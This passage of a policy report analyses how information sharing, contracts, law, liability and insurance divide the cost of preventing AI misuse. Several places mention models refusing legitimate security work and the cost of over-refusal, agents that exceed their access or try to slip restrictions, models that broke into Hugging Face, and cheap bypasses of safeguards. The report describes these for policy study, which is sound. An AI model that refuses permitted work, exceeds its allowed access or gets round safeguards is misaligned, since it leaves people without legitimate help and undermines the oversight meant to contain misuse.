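The organiser can vet members, but this would probably exclude many of the hobbyists and small companies that have the least protection. A large host could instead publish a classifier trained on the jailbreaks. Small operators would get some of the benefit without seeing the attacks, although attackers could download the classifier and practise against it.

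The signals that transfer most easily may be the traces that abuse leaves outside the model. If a host discovers that a customer has used its model to build a fake bank website, it can send the address to the bank's take-down company, which can deal with it like any other phishing site. The address is just as useful if the criminal used a self-hosted model, but there is no host to report it, so the first warning has to come from a security company or someone who received the scam.

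## Sharing arrangements among AI companies and governments

Since 2025, AI companies and the US government have set up several channels for exchanging warnings about attackers, jailbreaks and software flaws. The organisers have explained in some detail who may share what, but they have published very few results, so it is hard to tell whether sharing has stopped any abuse.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

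The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI developers have supported since its launch in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what the agreement covers.

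| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats to the models | Suspected attackers, their methods, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously |

The agreement is meant for dangers to national security and public safety, so it probably doesn't cover most ordinary fraud. A host that discovered another operation like the dating-app studio would have no obvious reason to report it through the Forum.

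Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a member can test its own model with a rival's jailbreak or generate training examples that fix the same weakness. It can't use the information to make its product more attractive in other ways.

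The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which can serve legitimate research or misuse. Each member would otherwise have to do this work itself, so the agreement lets members share a fixed cost as well as warnings.

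The Forum calls its first-year results "promising" and credits the exchange with concrete safety improvements at member companies. It hasn't published how many jailbreaks the members shared, how quickly they shared them, or an example of an attack that a warning stopped. Keeping individual jailbreaks secret is sensible, but publishing totals would give attackers little help. The most useful figures would be the percentage of shared jailbreaks that worked on the recipient's model and how long the recipient took to fix them.

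In Gordon and colleagues' economic model, companies left to themselves share nothing. That prediction is too strong for the Forum's members, who have shared something. But a company can satisfy a voluntary agreement by handing over jailbreaks it has already fixed, and without figures, outsiders can't tell how much more than that the members have shared.

### When the developers' own models are at stake

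In April 2026, American developers began to cooperate against distillation as well. They have a stronger commercial reason to share information about distillation than about most other abuse, because if Anthropic helps OpenAI block a distiller, the distiller will have a weaker model to sell in competition with Claude.

The Forum's members, however, agreed to share information about weapons and cyberattacks a year before the cooperation on distillation, so the order of events doesn't show that self-interest comes first. Nobody has published how much information is shared on either subject, so the amounts can't be compared.

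Distillation may also raise harder legal questions, because the suspected distillers compete with the companies that want to stop them. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and wrote that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable. He also gave Congress a public-safety reason to act: if a distiller releases the weights, criminals of all kinds can use the copied abilities without the original safeguards.

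### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader exchange, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) that would spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in February 2026 a draft memo on how to set it up was still going through government departments, and there was no timeline. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create a separate group later.

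The AI-ISAC had probably still not opened by September. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes federal, state and private initiatives that companies could join, but not the AI-ISAC. The omission is only indirect evidence, because the guide focuses on software flaws.

Existing sharing bodies doubt that a new one is necessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, already has forums for AI threats and exchanges information with other ISACs, which know how attacks affect their own industries. The government can already share intelligence about AI threats through these channels. Meserole similarly advised Congress to build on existing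 relationships, which would be faster than creating new institutions.

The IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, since a new body might compete with it for members and attention. The argument is still convincing for traces that abuse leaves outside a model, such as phishing sites, because a bank's ISAC is a natural place to send warnings about them.

It is weaker for jailbreaks and misbehaving agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no catalogue number to publish. People who run similar models most need the warning, and they may be spread across every industry. An AI-ISAC could reach them together, but only if it admitted more than the large developers.

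### Gold Eagle

The government has moved faster on software flaws. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find, and in July the administration announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, was operating. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes it as a group for coordination between AI developers and providers of essential services.

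Under the plan, AI companies, or others using their models, search software for flaws. Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates. The software's developers then write fixes, and operators of banks, hospitals and power networks install them. Coordinating the searches could save money, because ten companies wouldn't need to scan the same program separately. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, Gold Eagle was receiving and checking reports of flaws in July, but its administrators were still building a system to distribute them without leaks.

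The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle as a programme for cybersecurity vulnerabilities in software and networks, so Gold Eagle probably wouldn't handle a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, or a warning about a customer who uses a model for fraud. It could handle a flaw in the software that runs a model, such as the one that exposed the memory of Ollama servers. It might have sped up the first warning about that flaw, but thousands of operators would still have had to install the fix.

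Many of the terms remain unclear. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the launch announcement didn't say who could participate, how long participants could keep findings to themselves, or whether software companies had to fix the flaws they learned about. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

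A company may also hesitate to report its own weaknesses. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a lawyer who warns that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

Coordination within the government is also uncertain. CISA helps run Gold Eagle and has long experience with infrastructure operators, but the White House left it out of public discussions of its new AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the task force could struggle to work with those operators as a result.

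### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is important because lawyers worry about sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes its protections. Companies may share information about cyber threats with one another and with the federal government without antitrust liability. The Act also protects them from liability for certain kinds of monitoring, defence and sharing, and exempts the shared information from disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information from what they share.

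The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that regulators can't use the shared information against the company. Protection from lawsuits is stronger for information sent through designated Department of Homeland Security channels. A company that joins a new programme such as Gold Eagle should therefore check that the Act covers what it shares and how it shares it, as the Wiley Rein guide advises.

The Act doesn't specifically address AI, so it isn't clear how far it covers AI abuse. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks.

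The government's sharing programme defines an indicator as something observable that suggests an attack or a compromise of security. An IP address used to break into accounts clearly fits. A hidden instruction that makes a company's AI agent leak its files probably fits too, because the agent is part of the company's computer system. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice is harder to classify, since the attacker may have an ordinary account and break into nothing. A paying customer who asks a model to write romance scams fits even less well. The host may want to warn others about that customer, but doing so would carry more legal risk than sharing a conventional indicator.

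A November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, relays experts' concern that uncertainty about liability is a major reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools voluntarily. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that the GAO's 16 policy options include long-term liability protection.

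### Two lapses and a falling number of users

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December. By 23 November Congress had not extended it further.

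The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects more to CISA's past conduct than to the sharing of threat data. The Trump administration wants a straightforward extension. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle depends on the Act and would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

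The lapses could have tested whether legal protection matters, but no one has published measurements of sharing before, during and after them. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies might share less and that the market for some security services might collapse. Daniel told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

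These observations are compatible. An established exchange has contracts, staff and habits that can survive six weeks without legal protection, especially if its members expect Congress to restore the law. A new exchange must decide whether to build these when the law is due to expire in a few months. If this is right, the damage would fall mainly on new exchanges, including nearly all those for AI. This is an inference from one practitioner's account, and Daniel also saw other changes that reduced information sharing, such as fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to staff and funding cuts.

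Use of Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's standalone system for sending indicators from machine to machine, fell more sharply, and the decline began well before the lapses. The number of users fell by 65% between a peak in 2020 and September 2025, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2025). Participants sign an agreement, set up a server and connect it to their security equipment. Government agencies supply most of the indicators, and companies can contribute their own.

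The Act was in force throughout that period, so legal protection alone did not keep users in the system. The figure measures participation, not attacks prevented, and some users may have left because they could get similar indicators from an ISAC or a commercial feed. Even so, it suggests that legal protection may not be enough to attract members to an AI exchange. CISA told the inspector general that it had no near-term plan to close the system, even if the Act expired.

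### Who is left out

Large developers have more ways to take part than small hosts or self-hosters do.

| Arrangement | What it shares | Who can take part | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | The six member companies | Operating |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | AI developers, software companies and infrastructure operators, but with no full public list | Operating |
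| Automated Indicator Sharing | Conventional indicators | Organisations that sign an agreement and connect a server | Operating, with far fewer users than in 2020 |
| AI-ISAC | AI security threats | Undecided | Draft plan in February 2026 |
| SAFE | AI incidents and near misses | Developers and users of open and closed models | Draft proposal in August 2026 |

Many leading developers also have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including one to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

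The Forum's agreement leaves out independent hosts such as Fireworks and Together AI. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, but will start with other developers of leading models. Starting with them makes sense if the aim is to stop the most dangerous misuse, since they run the most capable models and can keep shared jailbreaks secure. It does little for small hosts, whose models are often vulnerable to attacks that stronger models resist.

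Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. Google belongs to the Forum, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models whose safeguards FAR.AI got past cheaply. A member can fail to act on a good warning, or the warning may not apply to its own model's weaknesses.

Only some developers of open-weight models take part in these arrangements. Meta belongs to the Forum. Gold Eagle includes developers of open models too, but the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't name them. The largest gap is among Chinese laboratories, none of which belong to the Forum, although many self-hosters run their models. Alibaba may therefore never learn through these channels about a jailbreak that works on Qwen, even if the Forum's members know about it.

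Chinese laboratories would be hard to include. American developers accuse several of them of distillation, and Meserole's request for guidance on export controls suggests that companies are unsure what they may send abroad. Companies could still publish a warning once a fix is available, or contact a Chinese laboratory directly about a particular flaw, without admitting it to a confidential exchange.

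Companies that favour open models have begun building their own arrangement. Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 with nearly 40 companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the initial list. The launch came days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had to fight the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because safety filters made closed American models less useful. Safeguards on hosted models can thus hinder defenders who need help quickly and have little influence over how the host sets those safeguards.

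In August the alliance, by then more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations and study the causes together (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The draft also allows SAFE to publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. These would help self-hosters more than a private pool of jailbreaks would, because operators could use them without joining SAFE or hiring someone to interpret raw reports.

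Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable part of SAFE. When an agent tries and fails to get past a restriction, the company running it has no duty or commercial reason to tell anyone, yet the same attempt might succeed elsewhere. But SAFE is still a draft, and reporting near misses takes staff time and mainly benefits others. SAFE faces the same free riding as the older exchanges unless members value the reputation or the reports they get in return.

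None of these arrangements can bind someone who self-hosts a model in order to misuse it. For honest self-hosters, the main obstacle is that somebody has to receive each warning, judge whether it applies and make the change. Even the free government system requires a server and an agreement, which are minor requirements for a bank but give a hobbyist good reason not to take part.

### Antitrust and privacy objections

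Competitors that exchange secrets may learn more than they need for safety. Information about a rival's dangerous capabilities, for instance, could reveal how advanced its unreleased model is. The Forum addresses this by limiting what members may discuss and how they may use what they learn. Gal-Or and Ghose recommended a similar approach for other industries, where companies could agree on security information but not on prices.

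Limits on use don't resolve the complaint that a closed group gives its members an advantage. If only six companies receive early warning of jailbreaks, their customers get better protection and their smaller competitors look less safe. Admitting more companies would reduce that advantage, but each new member could leak a jailbreak. Publishing finished tools partly avoids this conflict. The Forum says it wants to share more tools and resources across the industry, though it considers some too sensitive to release publicly.

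A shared list of banned customers would raise a different competition problem. If every leading host refused the same people, one mistaken ban could shut someone out of all the leading hosted models. The Forum's published examples include potential attackers but don't mention a common blacklist. Requiring each member to decide for itself whom to ban would reduce the risk.

Privacy was a major concern when Congress debated the 2015 Act, but supporters can point to a reasonably good record since then. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. The GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015* also cites a 2023 review that found federal agencies had removed personal information before sharing.

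That record mostly concerns conventional threat data, which usually contain far less personal information than conversations with an AI model. Removing the user's name from a long conversation may not be enough to hide who wrote it. Hosts can reduce the risk by sharing a jailbreak without the surrounding conversation, but this is harder when they are sharing evidence of a campaign that is visible only across many conversations. The reviews also examined federal agencies, so they offer little evidence of how carefully private companies would treat one another's data.

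## Who bears the cost under contracts, law and liability

A shared warning or a free classifier is useful only if someone has to act on it, and current contracts seldom require anyone to look for misuse. They mostly give the host the right to look and make the customer responsible for what happens. People outside the contract, such as scam victims, have to rely on legislation and the courts.

### Hosted services and cloud resale

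Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer is responsible for all activity under its account. If someone sues Anthropic because the customer or its users broke the usage policy, the customer must pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages. In return, Anthropic protects the customer only against claims that authorised use of Claude infringes intellectual property. For most other losses, each side's liability to the other is capped at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Anthropic may suspend a customer that breaks the rules, but it supplies the service "as is" and doesn't promise to detect abuse.

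OpenAI divided responsibility in much the same way in the May 2025 version of its business agreement. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers lose their protection against intellectual-property claims if they disable or ignore relevant safety features. This gives them a financial reason to leave those features on, though only for one kind of claim.

A customer's promise to cover damages protects Anthropic only to the extent that the customer can pay. A bank could reimburse Anthropic for a lawsuit, but a foreign company running fake dating apps might disappear. A company whose access key is stolen owes the fees that the thief runs up. It is less clear that the company must also cover lawsuits over the thief's conduct, because its promise covers only its own use and that of its users.

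Cloud companies that resell models also make customers responsible, and they add their own monitoring. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged exchanges. AWS doesn't share this traffic with the models' developers. Google, by contrast, requires cloud customers who use Fable 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. Monitoring of hosted use can therefore be fragmented even when everyone uses the same model, because Anthropic may see only part of a campaign if an abuser splits its accounts between the two clouds.

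How much a cloud company records also depends on the model and the customer. AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models. For most of its own models, Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from the logging of suspicious prompts. Microsoft accepts requests to change its filters or abuse monitoring only from customers that its account teams manage or that are in an eligible programme. Large customers can therefore avoid some central monitoring. Part of that work then moves to the customers, which usually have their own security staff.

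| Arrangement | Who must monitor | Who may monitor | Who answers for misuse, as between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Nobody, under the main contract | The developer | The customer |
| Cloud resale | Usually nobody, though clouds routinely log the most capable models | The cloud company, and sometimes the developer | The customer |
| Zero data retention at OpenAI | The customer must make sure its users follow the rules | OpenAI's automated checks, and the customer | The customer |
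| Open-weight licence | Nobody | The operator | The operator |

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a host deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Automated filters can still check each exchange, but the host can't look back for patterns across them. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers that get approval to opt out become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duty to moderate or report.

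Anthropic restricted this option in June 2026. Its *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and Anthropic has temporarily exempted some of them.

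OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed similar compromises. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns in records that the customer either stores itself or encrypts with its own keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem, while the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, and the customer's staff review the flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer's cloud provider bills it for storing, reading and moving the data.

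Storing two million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, about 8 gigabytes of plain text, costs less than a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. Staff time costs more, and the customer pays for it instead of the developer.

A company that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key has good reason to investigate its own alerts. The system works badly if the customer is the abuser. If the dating-app studio had qualified for the system, the studio would have received the alerts. Eligibility checks reduce this risk, and OpenAI can still act on the limited signal it receives. Anthropic says its system will detect misuse across sessions and accounts, but hasn't said whether it can link accounts at different customers, as investigators did in the reseller case.

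### Open-weight licences

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, the custom licence for earlier Gemma models, bans a list of uses and makes users solely responsible for the model's output. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it has no obvious way to do this on a user's own computer. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch for the newest version to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of banned uses.

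Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, is similarly permissive. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025) supplies Kimi K2 without warranty. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the only condition Moonshot added is that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". This condition protects Moonshot's brand but does nothing to prevent misuse.

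Dropping a licence's ban on certain uses probably makes little difference to criminals, who would ignore the licence anyway and whom the developer can't observe. It matters more for established companies, because the developer can no longer sue them under the licence for those uses.

An operator that rents machines from a cloud company takes on much the same work as one that owns its hardware. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers who run a model on dedicated virtual machines manage that infrastructure themselves. Microsoft hasn't evaluated the Anthropic models in its catalog or the open models it lists from outside libraries, and it advises all customers to run their own safety tests.

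### The cost of screening 2 million exchanges

Suppose a firm runs an open-weight model for its customers and screens 2 million exchanges a month with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Each exchange has 1,000 tokens, the firm's policy has 500, and each verdict has 300. The classifier therefore processes 3 billion input tokens a month and generates 600 million output tokens.

OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* listed two hosts for the classifier in November 2026. One charges $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written, so the firm would pay $225 plus $180, or $405 a month. The other charges $0.07 and $0.20, so the firm would pay $330.

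The number of false alarms affects the firm's costs far more than the price of the classifier does. If the firm also pays a part-time reviewer $10,000 a month, staff make up 96% of the total at the higher price. A reviewer who works 80 hours a month and spends five minutes on each case can handle 960 cases, or 0.048% of the exchanges. If the classifier flags 0.05%, the same share that Anthropic's final system refused, the reviewer can almost keep up. If it flags 1%, the firm has 20,000 cases a month and needs about 21 part-time reviewers, costing roughly $208,000.

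Computing is cheap only if the classifier can apply the whole policy at once. Zhang and colleagues found that it applies complicated policies much better one rule at a time. If the 500-token policy contained 29 rules, checking each separately would cost about $9,600 a month, nearly as much as the reviewer costs.

A firm with a tenth of the traffic would pay only $40.50 for the basic check, but it might still need the reviewer. Its cost per exchange would then be almost ten times as high. Hiring a reviewer jointly with other small firms would lower that cost, as long as the firms' customers allow outsiders to read their conversations.

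A bank that self-hosts for confidentiality has the same difficulty with the classifier, because an outside host would receive the text the bank wants to keep private. The bank could instead run the classifier on its own graphics processor, at the base price given earlier of $500 a month. The processor would have to handle an average of one exchange every 1.3 seconds, and a faster rate at busy times. yjernite estimates that a compressed version of Kimi K2 costs $6,500 a month to run, so the classifier would add relatively little to the computing bill for a large model.

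### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that trained the model and released it in the EU. A provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the provider must also test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

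Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes one must pay for the same tests as a company that keeps its model closed.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model usually becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

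Few self-hosters will reach this limit. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. The limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens to try to restore filtered knowledge. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on that many more tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one 17,000th of the limit. A company could probably train away a model's refusals without becoming a provider, because the test is based on the amount of training, not its effect on safety.

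An operator that leaves the model unchanged has none of the model provider's duties. Separate rules cover high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, whether or not the operator hosts the model itself. Outside those uses, the Act places much of the cost of pre-release testing on developers but doesn't require self-hosters to watch for abuse.

### Duties in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. Developers of very large models must report critical safety incidents to the state regardless of revenue. Most self-hosters are far too small for either requirement to apply to them.

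In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the scope of the audits is settled. The commitments are voluntary, unlike the duties in the EU.

These companies can spread the cost of an audit over a lot of use. Meta and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, so self-hosters may benefit from better testing before release. But an auditor who examines a developer's internal controls can't check what self-hosters do afterwards. Many self-hosters also run models from Chinese laboratories, which the agreement doesn't include.

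### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This generally means placing liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose preventing an expected loss of $5,000 would cost an operator $100 or the developer $1,000. Making the operator liable gives it a reason to spend the $100, whereas a liable developer will spend $1,000 unless it can arrange for the operator to act.

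The least-cost avoider differs from one kind of harm to another:

| Harm | Probable least-cost avoider | Reason | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user gets dangerous instructions by asking plainly | Developer | It trains the model once for everyone | Others can remove the training |
| A campaign spreads over many accounts | Host | It can compare the accounts | The accounts may be on several hosts |
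| A hidden instruction makes an agent send money | Operator | It chooses the agent's tools and permissions | Small operators may not know the risk |
| A stranger takes over an exposed server | Operator | Closing access may take one setting | The owner may be hard to reach |
| A criminal self-hosts a model to commit fraud | User | The criminal can simply stop | The victim may never identify the criminal |

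The principle supports making developers responsible for cheap precautions before release, such as filtering training data, which costs little but doesn't stop a determined attacker. A developer should therefore be liable for skipping such a step. But if it had to pay for every later misuse, it could fully protect itself only by not publishing the weights, because it can't recall them after release. Withholding the weights may be the cheapest way to prevent harm from a model that can help make weapons, but doing so to prevent ordinary fraud would deprive many honest users of the model.

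### When the least-cost avoider can't pay

Even if the victim of a scam run on a self-hosted model finds the criminal, the criminal may have no money to pay damages. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an operator owns $50,000 and has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the operator expects to lose only $500. It won't spend $2,000 a year to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent 50 times that amount in expected harm.

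When it isn't clear who could prevent a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Douglas Melamed (1972) suggested placing the cost on whoever can most easily pay or persuade the right party to act. This works fairly well among companies that have contracts with each other. A developer can charge a cloud company more if it doesn't monitor customers, and the cloud company can require its customers to take precautions. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who its self-hosters are, so it can't bargain with them.

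Lawmakers can instead place the cost on someone they can identify. Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's banks split the cost equally. Banks can delay suspicious payments and close accounts, regardless of which AI model the scammer used. But they may pass the cost on to all their customers, and they have a reason to block payments more readily, including legitimate ones.

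The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach for products sold after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects.

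This gives companies that sell products based on free models a reason to test them. It is less useful against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who attacks strangers hasn't sold them a defective product. The directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who loses only money to a scam would need another legal claim.

### Insurance

Insurance could help an operator pay for harm that exceeds its own funds. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims over errors made by AI products. But other insurers are reducing their exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

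An insurer could encourage safeguards by offering lower premiums to operators that use them, but it would have to inspect each operator, which adds another fixed cost that is hard for small operators to bear. Insurance protects victims only when they can make a claim against the policyholder, and it doesn't normally cover harm that the policyholder causes on purpose.

Shared models make these risks harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims, totaling $1 million, and will rarely receive more than 20. If all the operators run the same model and a single flaw causes all their losses at once, the expected cost is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. It would need much larger reserves, and its customers would have to pay for them.

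### Costs for outsiders and refused users

Much of the cost falls outside operators' safeguard budgets. Scam victims lose time, and also money if no bank or insurer reimburses them. Owners of hijacked Ollama servers also pay for other people's misuse. These owners are partly responsible because they left their servers open, but their carelessness was probably much less harmful than the hijackers' crimes.

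Central safeguards also burden users when they refuse legitimate requests. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* describes how security teams are hindered when a model won't analyse malicious software or explain an attack. Its example is the Hugging Face break-in, where switching to an open-weight model delayed the response. Talos argues that attackers face no such delay because they can choose models that don't refuse them.

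Talos is part of a company that sells security products, and it gives no figures for how often models refuse or how much time refusals waste. It also overstates the contrast with attackers, some of whom pay for models with fewer restrictions. Its advice to measure refusal rates is sensible, because a security team can't otherwise tell whether refusals cost it more than running another model would.

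The published rates depend on what developers count. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is for a system aimed mainly at weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic also restricts some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passes them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this affects under 5% of sessions. Many of those users would still get a usable answer from the older model.

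Even a low refusal rate can be expensive for users. In the screening example, a rate of 0.05% means 1,000 refusals a month. If half of them block legitimate work and each wastes half an hour of a professional's time at $60 an hour, users lose $15,000 a month. This is more than the firm spends on the classifier and the reviewer, but the firm has little reason to count it unless those users leave.

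Cloud companies now offer some security professionals fewer restrictions in return for more monitoring. Google logs the use of a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, and of certain Claude models when customers use them through Anthropic's programme for verified security work. A team that can't accept such monitoring can run its own model, but then it has to pay for the hardware and any safeguards.

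### Ways to pay for shared protection

A levy would make operators that benefit from shared safeguards help pay for them. In the earlier economic model, $1.8 million of common work protects 10 billion queries a year, so a levy would need to raise $180 per million queries. Charging by the query isn't practical for self-hosters, because nobody outside can count their queries. A levy on hosted services would be easier to collect, but it would make hosted users subsidise self-hosters and give them another reason to self-host. A levy could instead be based on revenue, like Britain's Economic Crime Levy, which charges larger firms that must follow money-laundering rules and helps fund work against financial crime.

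Governments could instead pay from general taxation, which makes most sense for safeguards that everyone can copy. A public set of 100,000 labelled examples, for instance, would cost $100,000 at the price assumed earlier. Taxpayers would also have to fund regular updates, because attackers would study the public examples.

Duties on hosts would place the cost on companies that can see the machines but not the conversations. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain powerful models. Strict identity checks could be expensive for small hosts. A more modest duty would require cloud companies to warn customers who leave AI servers open to the internet. It could cover about a third of the exposed Ollama servers, and the automated scans would probably cost little.

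Talos suggests that firms in one industry could jointly fund and govern a shared model without outside restrictions. They would have to agree on safety rules, and all of them might need the model at once during a large attack. They could fund a shared classifier in the same way, and it would need less computing than a large general model.

Developers are often best placed to provide tools for their own models because they already have the test results and the staff. A law requiring them to release a probe with the weights would add little to the cost of a large model, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by not paying for a probe. Honest self-hosters would still have to pay someone to review what the probe flags. A levy or public money could fund a shared review service, but its staff would need to read conversations that many operators chose self-hosting to keep private.
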